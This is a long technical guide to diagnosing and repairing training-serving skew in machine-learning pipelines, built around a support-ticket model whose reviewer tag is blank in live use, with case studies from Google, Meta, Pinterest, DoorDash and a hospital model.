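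For this reason, Google's course page on monitoring machine-learning systems recommends applying the same schema to training and live data and also checking statistics that the schema may not cover, such as the fraction of missing values. The team should measure that fraction before any code fills in defaults.

The same page recommends separate tests for the inputs that the model receives after processing. One test, for a category encoded as a set of yes-or-no columns, checks that exactly one of those columns contains a 1 in each row. A null tag encoded as all zeros fails this test. But if the analysts left out the column for the reference category, all zeros is a valid code for that category, and the test no longer works.

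### Matching the same ticket on both sides

A more direct check compares individual tickets. The live system logs a sample of the exact values the model receives, along with each ticket's number. When the support desk later exports those tickets for training, the software matches the logged and exported values by ticket number and compares each feature.

Ticket 4817 might have "looks serious" in the export and "none" in the log. If reviewers tag tickets at the usual rate, the two records disagree on 9.9% of tickets, including every ticket tagged "looks serious" in the export. The team should calculate the disagreement rate separately for each training value, because the overall rate can seem tolerable even when one value never matches.

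This join finds errors that leave the overall shares unchanged. If a bug gives each ticket the previous customer's plan, the proportions of free, basic and business customers stay the same even though many rows are wrong. It also finds values that changed after the prediction time, such as a customer's count of earlier tickets that had grown by the time the data was exported.

But a new model has no serving log to join. The support desk can create one before launch by running the live code on incoming tickets for a week or two without showing anyone the predictions. It then exports the same tickets once reviewers have finished with them. Replaying last year's tickets through the new code is not a substitute if the code reads them from the support database, because the database already contains their tags.

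### The largest change in any value's share

If the team can't match individual tickets, it can still compare distributions. For a feature with a limited set of values, Zinkevich and colleagues use the largest difference between any value's share in training and its share in live data. If *p*(*v*) is the share of value *v* in training and *q*(*v*) its share in live data, the distance is

*d* = max over *v* of |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|.

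When every live ticket has "none", the share of "looks serious" falls from 9.9% to 0 and the share of "none" rises from 90.1% to 100%. Both differences are 9.9 percentage points, so *d* is 0.099. A threshold of 1% triggers an alert, but a threshold of 10% does not, even though this change reduced the tag-only model's AUROC from 0.945 to chance.

More generally, if a column gets stuck on one value, *d* equals 1 minus that value's share in training, because that value's share rises by exactly this amount and no other value's share can fall by more. A 10% threshold will therefore miss any column that gets stuck on a value it already had in at least 90% of training rows. This is a serious gap because many useful warning signs are rare.

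A more familiar way to compare shares is a chi-square test, which gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sets of tickets came from the same source. Zinkevich and colleagues rejected it because, with enough data, it flags differences too small to matter. *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning*, an earlier paper by Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues from the same Google group, also reports that the test gives many false positives on large datasets.

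Suppose the share of "looks serious" is 9.9% in training and 10.1% in live use. With 10,000 tickets on each side, the chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.64, which is no evidence of a difference. With a million on each side, the p-value is about two in a million and would trigger an alert. The largest change is 0.2 percentage points in both cases and would hardly affect the model.

Song and He use a chi-square test or Fisher's exact test to decide whether the share of values that break a pattern has risen. They limited each column in their benchmarks to 1,000 values, and at that size the test is much less likely to flag a trivial difference than with larger samples.

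The Google group also considered measures such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The divergence doesn't depend on the number of rows in the same way, but it is hard to say what a threshold of 0.05 would mean for the support desk. An engineer who uses the largest change instead can decide that no value's share may move by more than one percentage point.

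However, a fixed limit doesn't account for the number of tickets. In a batch of 200 healthy live tickets, the share of "looks serious" typically differs from 9.9% by about two points by chance, so a one-point threshold would raise a false alarm on nearly two-thirds of such batches. The team would need about 8,000 live tickets for one point to equal three standard errors. A small support desk therefore has to wait for more tickets, use a wider threshold, or add another check.

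### Looking for constant columns

The obvious addition is an alert for any feature that has several values in training but only one in live use. This check needs far fewer rows. If tickets still had a 9.9% chance of carrying the "looks serious" tag, the probability that *n* tickets in a row would all lack it would be 0.901 to the power *n*. This falls below 0.001 at *n* = 67, so a support desk with a hundred tickets a day can run the check on the first evening.

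Rarer values need more live rows. If a column's less common value occurs in 1% of the training data, reaching the same confidence takes 688 live rows. If it occurs in 0.1%, it takes about 6,900.

The calculation assumes that tickets are independent, which is only roughly true. An outage produces many alarming tickets in an hour, while a quiet Sunday may produce none, so it is safer to wait for both 67 tickets and a normal working day. The probability also applies to each column separately, so a team that runs this check on 1,000 independent columns at a probability of 0.001 should expect about one false alarm each time.

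A column can also be useless in live use without being constant. If a few reopened tickets arrive with their old tags, the column has two live values and passes the check for constants. The share of "looks serious" might then be 0.2%, which still triggers an alert under the one-point limit on changes, so the two checks work best together.

For numeric features, the share of each exact value is usually not meaningful. TensorFlow's documentation instead uses an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. It ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they have no values in common. A feature that is always −999 in live use would score 1 if the training data never contained −999.

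### What these checks have found at Google

Zinkevich and colleagues counted alerts over 30 days in more than 700 machine-learning pipelines. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Pipelines that checked for it | Pipelines with an alert | Share of those that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column in the data but not in the schema | 100% | 10% | 65% |
| Column in the schema but not in the data | 97% | 6% | 53% |
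| Too few rows with a value | 97% | 3% | 82% |
| Category value outside the allowed list | 45% | 6% | 66% |

A missing column is the problem most like that of `reviewer_tag`, and only about half of the teams that got this alert fixed it. Some of the others may have known that the column did not matter. Teams fixed columns with too few values at a high rate, which suggests that they found that alert more useful, though the counts do not measure how much any repair improved a model.

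Google Play provides better evidence on that point. Its team repaired features that were always missing, which a presence check can detect, and app installs rose 2% as a result. This is a direct measure of the benefit to the product, but it covers several features at once and is one success from a company where hundreds of teams use the system.

Another Google team used machine learning to decide when to ask for feedback inside apps. The checks found three problems in its new pipeline. The most damaging was a text feature with lower-case values in live use and mixed-case values in training. The model treated these as different values, so although the column was full and its type was correct, the live values had never occurred in training. Converting the training values to lower case measurably improved the model. A third team was moving its model to a new platform when an alert showed that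 a significant fraction of the training data lacked some features. The engineers traced this to a bug in the code that generated the data.

### When the fault enters the training data

Comparing training data with live data doesn't reveal a fault that is in both. Zinkevich and colleagues give the example of a team that trains a new model every day on the previous day's live records. An engineer changes the live code and accidentally breaks a call to another system, so one feature becomes −1 on some requests. The value is present and is a whole number, so it passes the presence and type checks, and the model keeps making predictions, but less accurately. The next day's training data includes the −1 values, so it matches the live data from then on.

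*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop at Meta, using the example of an app release in which audio doesn't work. The held-out rows come from the same faulty records as the training rows, so a retrained model can still pass its test. Repairing the audio then causes a second drop in performance, because the latest model has learned from the broken values.

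A schema helps here only if it stays fixed while the data changes. A months-old rule that the count of earlier tickets can't be negative will catch −1 on the first day it appears. If the team drafts a new schema from each day's data, −1 soon becomes an allowed value. For the same reason, the team should keep statistics from a period when the model worked well and compare new data with those as well as with the latest training set.

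### Columns in the wrong place

Song and He measured how much a mismatch between training and test data can lower a model's scores, using 11 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. They left the training data unchanged but swapped columns of categories in the test data to imitate an unannounced change in the source table. XGBoost's scores fell by up to 78%.

Their own method, which learns text patterns from millions of other columns, detected the swap in 8 of the 11 tasks and raised no false alarms. But the three tasks it missed included the one in which the score fell by 78%. A pattern describes the form of a value, such as three letters followed by two digits, so it presumably can't distinguish two columns whose values look alike. A comparison of shares might have distinguished them. The experiment swapped columns instead of blanking them, but it shows that the number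 of problems detected can be a poor measure of the damage avoided.

### False alarms and ignored alerts

Meta already had schema checks, which Shankar and colleagues call "necessary but not sufficient". The company also encouraged engineers to set alerts for any feature whose *completeness*, the share of rows with a value, fell by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

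Part of the problem was scale, because a dataset at Meta can have tens of thousands of features, and bugs break a few of them almost every day. Many features are unimportant to the model, and others are near copies of one another, so one fault can set off hundreds of alerts.

The team's replacement, GATE, groups features that tend to change together and calculates six statistics for each feature every day. It compares these with the previous week's and raises an alert when the overall pattern is unlike that of earlier days. The team tested GATE on two months of Instagram data with more than 20,000 features, using thresholds that caught 90% of the days with a real problem in the model. On average, the share of alerts that were correct was 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method. It was 2.9 times as high on the first dataset and 1.3 times as high on the second, where problems occurred on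 about half of the days and were easier to guess.

GATE is a poor choice for `reviewer_tag`, though, because it compares live data with earlier live data, and a tag that has been blank since launch is part of its baseline. It also needs at least a week of history before its alerts are informative. Shankar and colleagues suggest simple completeness checks for the first week and for models with few features, and both conditions apply to the ticket model.

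They also criticize tests based on a maximum difference, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each cutoff in two datasets and takes the largest gap. They argue that the gap could be large even if only 1% of rows were wrong and the model was unaffected. This can't happen with the standard test, because changing 1% of rows can't move any share by more than one percentage point. But their implementation compares 99 percentiles, which are values of the feature instead of shares, and a few extreme values can change those percentiles a lot. The objection therefore does not apply to the largest-change distance for a tag.

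Their more general point does apply, since the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the model. A team with a few dozen features can use the blanking test to set strict limits for features whose loss would greatly reduce accuracy and loose ones for the rest. Shankar and colleagues considered weighting alerts by feature importance but found it impractical at Meta, where models are retrained often and many have no clear importance scores.

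### Current tools and how they can miss the tag

TensorFlow Data Validation lets engineers set a separate limit on how much each feature can change. TensorFlow's tutorial, which uses records of Chicago taxi trips, sets the limit for payment type at 1%.

BigQuery, Google Cloud's database product, has a similar comparison, but its defaults would miss the change in the tag. *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* gives a default threshold of 0.3 for a categorical column, and the tag changed by only 0.099. Switching to Jensen–Shannon divergence would not help, because the tag would score only about 0.05. The team can set a threshold of 0.01 for this column, but they would first have to know that it needs one.

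**The function compares only columns that exist in both the training data and the live data.** If the table of live tickets has no `reviewer_tag` column, the function calculates no statistics for it and reports no anomaly, so it misses the most complete form of the failure. According to the documentation, the function leaves schema validation to the separate function that makes predictions. A team should compare the two lists of column names before it looks at any distances.

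The same page gives an example script that retrains the model automatically after an alert. Retraining would not fix the problem with `reviewer_tag` if the new training table came from the support database, because reviewers would have filled in the tags by then. The new model would learn to rely on the tag just as the old one did.

Google Cloud's separate monitoring service can have a related problem. Google Cloud's *Provide schemas to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Monitoring* explains that, for a model that answers live requests, the service usually works out the schema from the first 1,000 requests. If those requests contain no tag, the schema may leave it out too. For batches of predictions, the service uses the training data instead. Engineers can also supply their own schema, which lists each feature's name and type, and the ticket team should do so.

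Feast, an open-source system that stores features and supplies them to models, added built-in monitoring in version 0.64. Yejare, Kathole and Arceo explain in *Data Quality Monitoring in Feast 0.64* that Feast can record a baseline when engineers first register a group of features. It then tracks the share of nulls and the most common values, both in the stored data and in the logs of what live models received. For the ticket model, an engineer could see a mixture of tags in the stored data and only "none" in the logs. Someone still has to look at the charts or connect the measurements to an alert system through Feast's programming interface.

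**Declaring a feature optional in live use stops the alert.** Some columns should be missing from live data, especially the label. In the taxi tutorial, the label is based on the tip, so the check on live data flags the tips column as missing. The engineer fixes this by declaring that tips are not part of the serving environment.

An engineer who gets the same message about `reviewer_tag` can remove it with the same line of code, which declares the feature absent in live use. The declaration is true, since live tickets don't have tags, but the model still uses the tag. Lowering the required share of rows to zero also removes the message. A simple safeguard is to have the software block the launch if the model uses any feature declared absent in live use.

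Many projects may have no such checks. For *MLmisFinder* (2026), Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues scanned the code of 817 open-source projects that use machine-learning services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They found no check for mismatched schemas in 789 projects and no monitoring for data changes in 803. They acknowledge that some projects may run these checks outside their code, and that projects with simple or standard datasets may not need a schema. The scan also looked for comparisons between training and test data, so a project that passed might never check its live data.

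### Leaks that pass every check

All of these methods look for differences between training and live data, so they cannot detect a leaked feature that looks the same in both. Antibiotic orders in a sepsis model, for example, are present in live use, have the right type and arrive at about the usual rate, but they reflect what a doctor already suspects. Blood-pressure drugs in a model of new hypertension cases would also pass these checks.

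Whether a presence check catches the problem can depend on when the model runs. In an example from Google's course page, a model predicts whether a new patient has cancer, and one of its inputs is the name of the hospital. Some hospitals specialize in cancer, so the name is a strong clue in the training data. Most new patients have no hospital yet, because the prediction is supposed to help assign one, and a presence check would catch the blanks. If the clinic ran the model after assigning a hospital, the check would pass, but the prediction would largely repeat what the staff had already decided.

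A schema can include the label among the inputs without causing an alert. Google Cloud's example schema for its monitoring service lists a feature called `TenYearCHD` alongside age, body mass index and cigarettes per day. In a widely used public table from the Framingham heart study, the column with that name is the outcome and records whether the patient developed coronary heart disease within ten years. The example only shows the file format, but requests to a model with that input would satisfy the schema as long as each one contained a value of the right type.

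The checks can also miss gaps that affect only a small group of cases. If 2% of tickets arrive by phone and the phone system never sends the customer's plan, no value's share can change by more than two points. The schema above would catch this because it requires a plan on 99% of tickets, but a 95% requirement would not. Running the checks separately for each source of tickets makes the gap obvious, since the plan is missing from every phone ticket.

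## Tracing the cause when a model does well offline and badly in live use

If nobody has set up schema checks, or engineers have silenced the alerts, the first sign of a blank feature may be a disappointing live result. Pinterest's investigation of its advertising model began this way, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), which summarizes the engineers' February 2026 post. The model estimates how likely a user is to buy something or sign up after seeing an ad. In the middle of the ad system, it narrows a large pool of candidate ads to a set that a later model ranks for the auction. New versions reduced offline error by 20–45% compared with the model in production, but in live tests the cost per conversion for important groups of advertisers stayed flat or rose slightly.

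The engineers listed possible causes in the evaluation, the serving system and the rest of the ad system, and asked of each whether it could explain the gap by itself. A team with the same problem can work in this order, which puts the cheap checks first:

1. Confirm the offline result.
2. Rule out timeouts and other serving errors.
3. Log the exact feature values that the live model receives.
4. Count how often each feature has a value.
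5. Run the logged values through the offline model.
6. Restore one group of features at a time and see how much of the gap closes.

### Checking the evaluation and the servers

Pinterest's engineers rescored the old and new models on identical data from three kinds of log: ads that had won an auction, all the candidates from complete requests, and candidates from partial requests. They also rebuilt the datasets, dealt with outliers and compared the models at every level of predicted conversion rate. The new model performed better in every comparison, so a faulty offline evaluation alone could not explain the live result.

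This check can catch a calculation error or an odd sample, but like any held-out test, it can't catch a feature that is missing only in live use. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that leaving some negative cases out of the test set, as LinkedIn does in training, inflates the offline AUROC and makes it a weaker guide to live results.

Another possible cause was *exposure bias*. The old model was choosing most of the ads that users saw, which could have put a new model with a small share of the traffic at a disadvantage. The engineers raised the new model's share from about 20% to about 70%, but its predictions remained miscalibrated. They also compared the two models' success rates and response times, including response times for the slowest 1% of requests, and found the new model no worse.

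Averages like these can hide failures that affect only a few cases. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studies a University of Michigan model that predicts which hospital patients will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days. When the researchers later recomputed the scores from the research database, 46 of 26,864 hospital stays had a very different score, and 41 of those 46 included many of the days when the system had failed. A support desk should therefore look individually at the cases where its live and recomputed scores differ most before deciding that a feature is the cause.

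### Logging the inputs and counting the blanks

Pinterest's model uses an *embedding* of each ad, a list of numbers that summarizes the ad. A separate program computes the embedding from the ad's features and stores it in an index before a request comes in. A log of live requests would contain a complete embedding for every ad, even if most of the program's inputs had been blank, so the engineers needed to know what inputs the program had used.

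They compared a table of the features used in training with a dashboard showing how often each feature had a value in live use. Nobody had connected several influential groups of features to the embedding program:

- settings that control whom an ad targets
- counts of conversion-related visits outside Pinterest over the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days
- content annotations and image embeddings

Google Play's model had the same problem, but there a presence check on the model's inputs was enough to find it.

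An overall count can hide gaps in a small group, as with the tickets that arrive by phone. Before the redesign described in *Memory Layer*, Instagram's system could score 96% of items, but for videos less than 15 minutes old it had a stored embedding only 10–20% of the time. The system gave items without one a fixed low score, which hurt the newest videos most.

### Four scores that show where the loss occurs

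Once the support desk has dealt with the logged tickets, the team knows which ones it escalated and can compute four AUROCs:

| Score | Tickets | Feature values | Who computes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Last year's | Export | Offline model |
| Replay | New | Export | Offline model |
| Logged | New | Serving log | Offline model |
| Live | New | Serving log | Live system |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. A drop between the held-out and replay scores comes from a change in the tickets, including how the desk decides which ones to escalate. A drop from replay to logged comes from the feature values, and a drop from logged to live comes from the software that runs the model. The model that has only the reviewer's tag scores 0.945, 0.945, 0.5 and 0.5, so the feature values account for the entire loss.

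The comparison between the logged and live predictions can start on the first day, because it doesn't need outcomes. Given the same input, the two systems should return the same number, apart from rounding. LinkedIn's engineers built a similar check when they rewrote the site's feed-ranking system. They scored logged sessions offline, compared the results with the live scores and found numerous bugs in the live software. Many came from features that the two systems computed differently, because the new design could no longer use the shared code for preparing features. To catch such bugs, a team needs to log the raw inputs as well as the final feature values, since a wrong final value will produce the same wrong score in both systems.

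DoorDash, a food-delivery company, used a replay to investigate a model that ranks restaurant ads. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) describe a version of the model with more than 40 new features. Its AUROC was about 4% lower in live use than offline. They considered three explanations: the live features differed from the offline ones, the data had changed over time, or the serving system was unstable.

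They had run the new model on live traffic without using its predictions. For the replay, they took the same ad impressions and attached feature values in the way they had for training, by looking up each value from the day before. If the score recovered, the features were to blame, and if it stayed low, the data had changed. These are the new model's results, relative to the production model's live AUROC in September:

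| Test | Feature values | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| June, offline | Looked up from the day before | +2.1% |
| September, replay | Looked up from the day before | +2.05% |
| September, live | As the live model received them | −1.80% |

Replaying the September traffic gave a result nearly as good as June's, so Song and colleagues concluded that the features were the main cause. The production model also scored 0.77% higher in June, so June was a slightly easier month. Comparing results within September avoids this difference and gives a loss of 3.85 percentage points.

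The replay changed both the features and the system computing the predictions, so it could not rule out a fault in the live software. Song and colleagues provisionally set that explanation aside because they had seen no obvious outage in the logging service, which is fairly weak evidence. They later tested for such a fault more directly by scoring the logged live values offline.

Ötles and colleagues used the same method to separate the effects of time and the data pipeline. The model's AUROC was 0.778 on the previous year's patients and 0.767 in live use. When the team extracted the same live patients' data from the research database, it was 0.783. The model therefore ranked the newer patients slightly better when given research data, but the live pipeline lowered its AUROC by 0.016. Neither the total drop nor the pipeline's effect was statistically significant.

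The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.023 between the two years and by only 0.003 because of the pipeline. The pipeline thus appeared to account for the loss in ranking, while most of the loss in calibration came with the change in year. A team that looked at only one of these measures could have blamed the wrong cause.

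### Restoring one group at a time

If the replay score is high and the logged score is low, the team can take the logged values, replace one group of features at a time with the exported values for the same tickets, and rescore the tickets. This reverses the blanking test and shows which group accounts for the loss.

In the hospital study, 77% of the model's 8,070 features differed between the live and research data at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. Those counts suggest a serious problem throughout the data, but restoring the features group by group pointed mostly to one source. On data from the first five months or so, the live AUROC was 0.769:

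| Group restored | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Medications from earlier visits | 0.787 |
| Medications during the current stay | 0.774 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 |
| Diagnoses from earlier visits | 0.767 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 |

The last three groups appeared to make the model worse, but there were only 188 infections that year, so changes of a few thousandths may well be noise.

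Restoring a group can also bring back information that nobody had at prediction time. For example, the start and end dates of a prescription may change as doctors revise the treatment. If the export contains the final dates, using them can raise the score without showing that a better live pipeline could do the same. Before promising an improvement, the team has to check when the database stored the restored values.

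Groups with overlapping information complicate this test, as they do the blanking test. If the model needs both of two groups, restoring one at a time may have almost no effect. It therefore helps to also run the test in reverse, starting from the exported values and replacing one group at a time with its live values.

### What Pinterest repaired, and a second cause

Pinterest's engineers added the missing features to the embedding program and confirmed on the dashboard that live ads now had them. The live error fell for this model and for models of user engagement, especially on shopping traffic. They also changed a default setting so that features added for the later ranking model are automatically considered for the earlier one.

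The engineers found a second fault in how the model compares users and ads. One network turns a user's request into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for each ad. The score is the *dot product* of the two lists, the sum of the products of matching entries. In the offline test, both networks came from the same version of the model. In live use, the engineers updated the request network on its own schedule, while rebuilding and deploying a large index of ads could take days. The model therefore compared request embeddings from one version with ad embeddings from several earlier versions.

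Suppose one version of the embedding model represents a request and a matching ad both as (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. The next version might represent both as (0, 1), which also gives 1. If the request's embedding comes from the new version and the ad's from the old one, the dot product is 0, although both embeddings are complete and correct. In practice, successive versions are usually more alike than this.

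To measure the effect, the engineers kept the request network fixed and varied the age of the ad embeddings. The mismatch hurt simpler models somewhat, but not enough to explain the live results. It hurt a more complex design called DHEN much more, at least on some parts of the data. The engineers now prefer to use a single version to compute all the embeddings in a large index, and they test every new family of models for sensitivity to mixed versions.

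Mixed versions can hurt performance in other systems too. *SilverTorch* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which the user side of a new model was ready within minutes, but the index of items took more than four hours to build. In 2022, an incorrect version switch reduced production performance metrics by 30%. Counting blanks can't reveal mixed versions, so the log needs a version number for each embedding. *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes a serving design that returns this number with the embedding and uses it to select the matching model.

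It's unclear how much of Pinterest's gap remained. According to sysdesign-wiki, the two repairs closed most of the difference between the system the engineers thought they were running and the one they had. But Pinterest published no figures for the change in cost per conversion, how often the missing features had values, or the damage done by mixed versions.

Part of the remaining problem lay outside the model. Of several new versions that did well offline, only one or two clearly improved live results, and those were the ones that passed more of the eventually successful ads to the next stage. Bids and budgets in the auction could also prevent better predictions from lowering costs. Both explanations are plausible, but without figures nobody outside Pinterest can tell how much of the problem they account for.

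Meta published the gap that remained after it redesigned its Instagram system. The difference between training and live error fell from 12.11% to 1.64% on one task, but only from 5.24% to 3.42% on another. The team attributes the remaining difference to rounding in live use, slightly old embeddings, and training without any missing embeddings. It did not measure these three effects separately.

### Values that arrive late or never leave

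At DoorDash, the features did reach the live model, but many of their values were old. The company had built the training data on the assumption that each day's values would be available the next day. In the logs, most values were two or three days old, because they took time to compute and upload.

DoorDash's live feature store also failed to delete values that had become null. It replaced old values only when new ones arrived, so if a customer stopped ordering from a restaurant, their old order count could stay in the store indefinitely. Song and colleagues treated any value more than four days old as such a leftover. By this rule, leftovers made up between 1% and 46% of the live values for the ten most important new features.

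**Leftover values make a feature look more complete than it is.** Because of them, the affected features had fewer blanks in live use than in training, so an alert for missing values would not have fired. A team should investigate any large difference in the number of blanks, even when live use has fewer.

To test the explanation, Song and colleagues built four training sets with feature values one, two, three and four days old. Offline AUROC fell as the values got older, with the largest drop between one day and two. Training and testing with a more realistic delay then reduced the gap between offline and live AUROC from 4.3% to 0.76%.

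Some of that reduction came from a lower offline score, because older values predict less well, so the reduction does not measure how much the live model improved. Song and colleagues report that this version brought the largest business gain of any ads ranking model that year, but it also included other feature improvements. Using a realistic delay doesn't remove the leftovers either.

### Absent, stale, leaked, or a different population

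With the serving log and the export side by side, each cause leaves a different sign:

| Cause | Value in the serving log | Value in the export for the same case |
|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | Blank or a constant default | Real value, stored before the prediction |
| Stale feature | Correct value from an earlier date | The value that was current at the prediction |
| Leaked feature | Blank or incomplete | Value stored after the prediction |
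| Changed population | Same as the export | Same as the log, but distributed differently from last year |

Almeida suggests looking for leakage if a feature is null on every live case, and for timeouts or software errors if it is null on only some. This is a useful first guess, but Pinterest's features were missing because nobody had connected them, not because of leakage. To tell these two causes apart, the team has to check when the database stored each value, as in the audit.

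Staleness is easy to miss in features that change slowly. If 5% of a feature's values change each day, a value that is three days late will still be right about 86% of the time (0.95³). The team should therefore check whether the live value matches an earlier one in cases where the value changed recently. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* argues that the period a feature summarizes largely determines how stale it gets. DoorDash's figures also suggest that short periods carry more risk. A feature covering a single day had 35.7% of its values change from one day to the next, compared with 4–11% for features covering a month or more.

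Leakage can affect only part of a feature, especially when the feature is a list of past events. *USDB* (2026), a description of ByteDance's storage system for recommendations, explains that a record of someone watching a long video may arrive minutes or hours late. A training set built from event times alone can therefore include the video even though its record had not reached the live model at the time of the prediction. The list in the log is then shorter than the one in the export. ByteDance saves a marker with each prediction that shows which records had arrived, and uses it to exclude later ones from training. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes the more common method of saving the features themselves at the moment of the request.

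A changed population is harder to recognize from summary figures alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Average listening might fall because people are using the service less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because a faulty database join can't match some users to their listening records and gives them zeros, even though they are as active as before. The two cases can look identical in a chart of the feature. Checking some of the zeros against the original listening records would show which had happened.

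Guessing wrong about whether the population or only the recorded values have changed can be worse than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's live F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, without knowing the outcomes. One method assumes that the population has changed and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The other, optimal transport, assumes that only the recorded values have changed.

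| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Users less active | Join fails for half of users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Assume the population changed | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Assume the recording changed | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Comparing groups of users can help distinguish a real change in behavior from a fault in the data. In a worked example from *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a company suddenly sends 22% more offers to customers its model predicts will leave. A competitor's campaign would probably affect some groups more than others, but recorded activity has fallen equally in all of them. The engineers trace the activity feature back to a table of user sessions and suspect a recent update to the software that records sessions. When they run the model on data saved before the update, activity and offers return to normal.

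That last test doesn't settle the cause, because older data would also look normal if customers had really become less active since then. Comparing users who have the update with similar users who don't, on the same day, would be more convincing. An even drop across all groups is also only a hint of a software fault, since a holiday can affect everyone and a fault can affect just one type of phone.

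A model can also be used on the wrong population from its first day in live use. Almeida describes a bank that trained a model on customers' first loans and then mistakenly used it on later loans too. Such cases appear in the serving log but not in the export, so a join that keeps only matching rows silently drops them. The team should keep the unmatched rows and find out where they came from before comparing any features.

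## Repairing the model: remove the feature, supply it, or train for its absence

Once the support desk knows that `reviewer_tag` is causing the loss, it can choose a repair based on how often the feature is missing in live use and whether anyone could supply it by prediction time.

| Missing in live use | Available by prediction time? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Always | No | Retrain without it |
| Always | Yes, but nobody has connected it | Retrain without it for now, connect and log it, then retrain with it |
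| Sometimes | In some cases | Use two models, or blank it at random during training |
| Unpredictably, for many features | Usually | Train against the loss of any few features |

### If the feature is always missing

Every live tag is blank, so the best available prediction is the probability of escalation given the other features. This is P(*y* | *c*), where *c* is the core part of the input in the definition by Tanaka and colleagues. If only the tag has changed, this probability is the same for last year's tickets and new ones, and a model trained on last year's table without the tag column estimates it directly. With enough data and a flexible enough model, no other model trained on that table would predict live escalations better.

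Blanking the tag in every training row has the same effect as removing it. The column then has only one value, so a decision tree can't split on it, and in a linear model or neural network it adds only constants that the intercepts can absorb. This is convenient when the live software expects a fixed list of columns, but the blank must match what the live system sends. If a network trains on a column of zeros, the weights on that column keep their random starting values, and the network would multiply a live value of −999 by those weights.

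After removing the tag, the model has to be refitted rather than just stripped of the tag's weight, because the other weights have to change too. In the linear example from Zhou and colleagues, where *X*₂ = *aX*₁ + *ν*₂ and *Y* = *bX*₁ + *cX*₂ + *ν*_Y, removing *X*₁ changes the best weight on *X*₂ from *c* to *c* + *ab*/(*a*² + 1). The added term is the part of *X*₁'s effect that *X*₂ can predict. With *a* = −3, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this term is −0.9 and the new weight is 0.1, as found earlier.

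If the test rows still contain tags, the retrained model will have a lower held-out score than the old one. The drop doesn't mean worse performance in live use, where the tags are empty, but a team that chooses models by that score will reject the repair. A fair comparison uses the old model's score with the tags blanked.

Sometimes the team can't retrain, for instance because it bought the model. Catoire and colleagues describe *marginalization*, which averages a model's predictions over the possible values of the missing feature, weighted by their probability given the other features. For the ticket whose text implies a 50% chance of escalation, the chance of a "looks serious" tag is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 45.5%. The old model returns 98.9% with the tag and 9.2% without it, so the weighted average is 0.455 × 98.9% + 0.545 × 9.2% = 50%, which is correct. The desk would need a second model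 to predict the tag from the text, and errors in either model would affect the result.

### Why a new fill value or threshold is only a stopgap

Two quicker repairs are to fill the blank with the tag's training average and to lower the score at which the desk flags a ticket. In a logistic regression these are the same repair, because any constant in place of the blank adds the same amount to every ticket's log-odds.

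If tag and text are independent given the label, a lower threshold can give the right decisions. A ticket that should score 50% scores about 9%, so the desk can flag everything above 9%. But when blank tags have changed the order of the tickets, no threshold can restore it. In the earlier example, any threshold low enough to catch the plain outage report also flags the vague message that outranked it. The lower threshold also fails once some tickets arrive with real tags, because the desk will then flag tickets that a reviewer has already judged ordinary.

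Filling in an average is much safer if the team also does it during training. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that a flexible enough model can learn the right predictions from filled-in data for almost any way of filling the gaps. The proof covers new cases whose gaps have the same causes as those in the training data, so it doesn't apply when values first go missing after launch.

### Connecting the feature and logging it

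The customer's plan exists before the ticket arrives, so the desk can connect the billing database to the live system. It should also start logging the exact inputs the live model receives for every ticket, including blanks and defaults. When a ticket's outcome is known, the team adds it to that ticket's logged row and uses the completed rows as the next training set.

Training and live inputs then come from the same code. If a connection fails, the gap appears in the training data too, and `reviewer_tag` is blank in every logged row even if nobody deletes it.

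The main drawback is the wait for new data. A desk with 100 tickets a day needs 100 days to log 10,000 tickets, of which about 1,000 will be escalations. A bank that predicts defaults within a year can't label its first logged loans until the year is over. The new data may also cover only one season. In the meantime, the desk can log the plan but run a model that doesn't use it.

Reconstructing past values avoids the wait, but it is safe only if the source kept its old values along with the times it stored them, and if the team allows for delays in the live system, as DoorDash had to.

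The serving log is a good test of a reconstruction. The team can rebuild the plan for the few weeks the log covers and compare it with the logged value ticket by ticket, paying special attention to customers who had just changed plans. If the values nearly always agree, the team can rebuild earlier months with some confidence, provided the systems worked the same way then.

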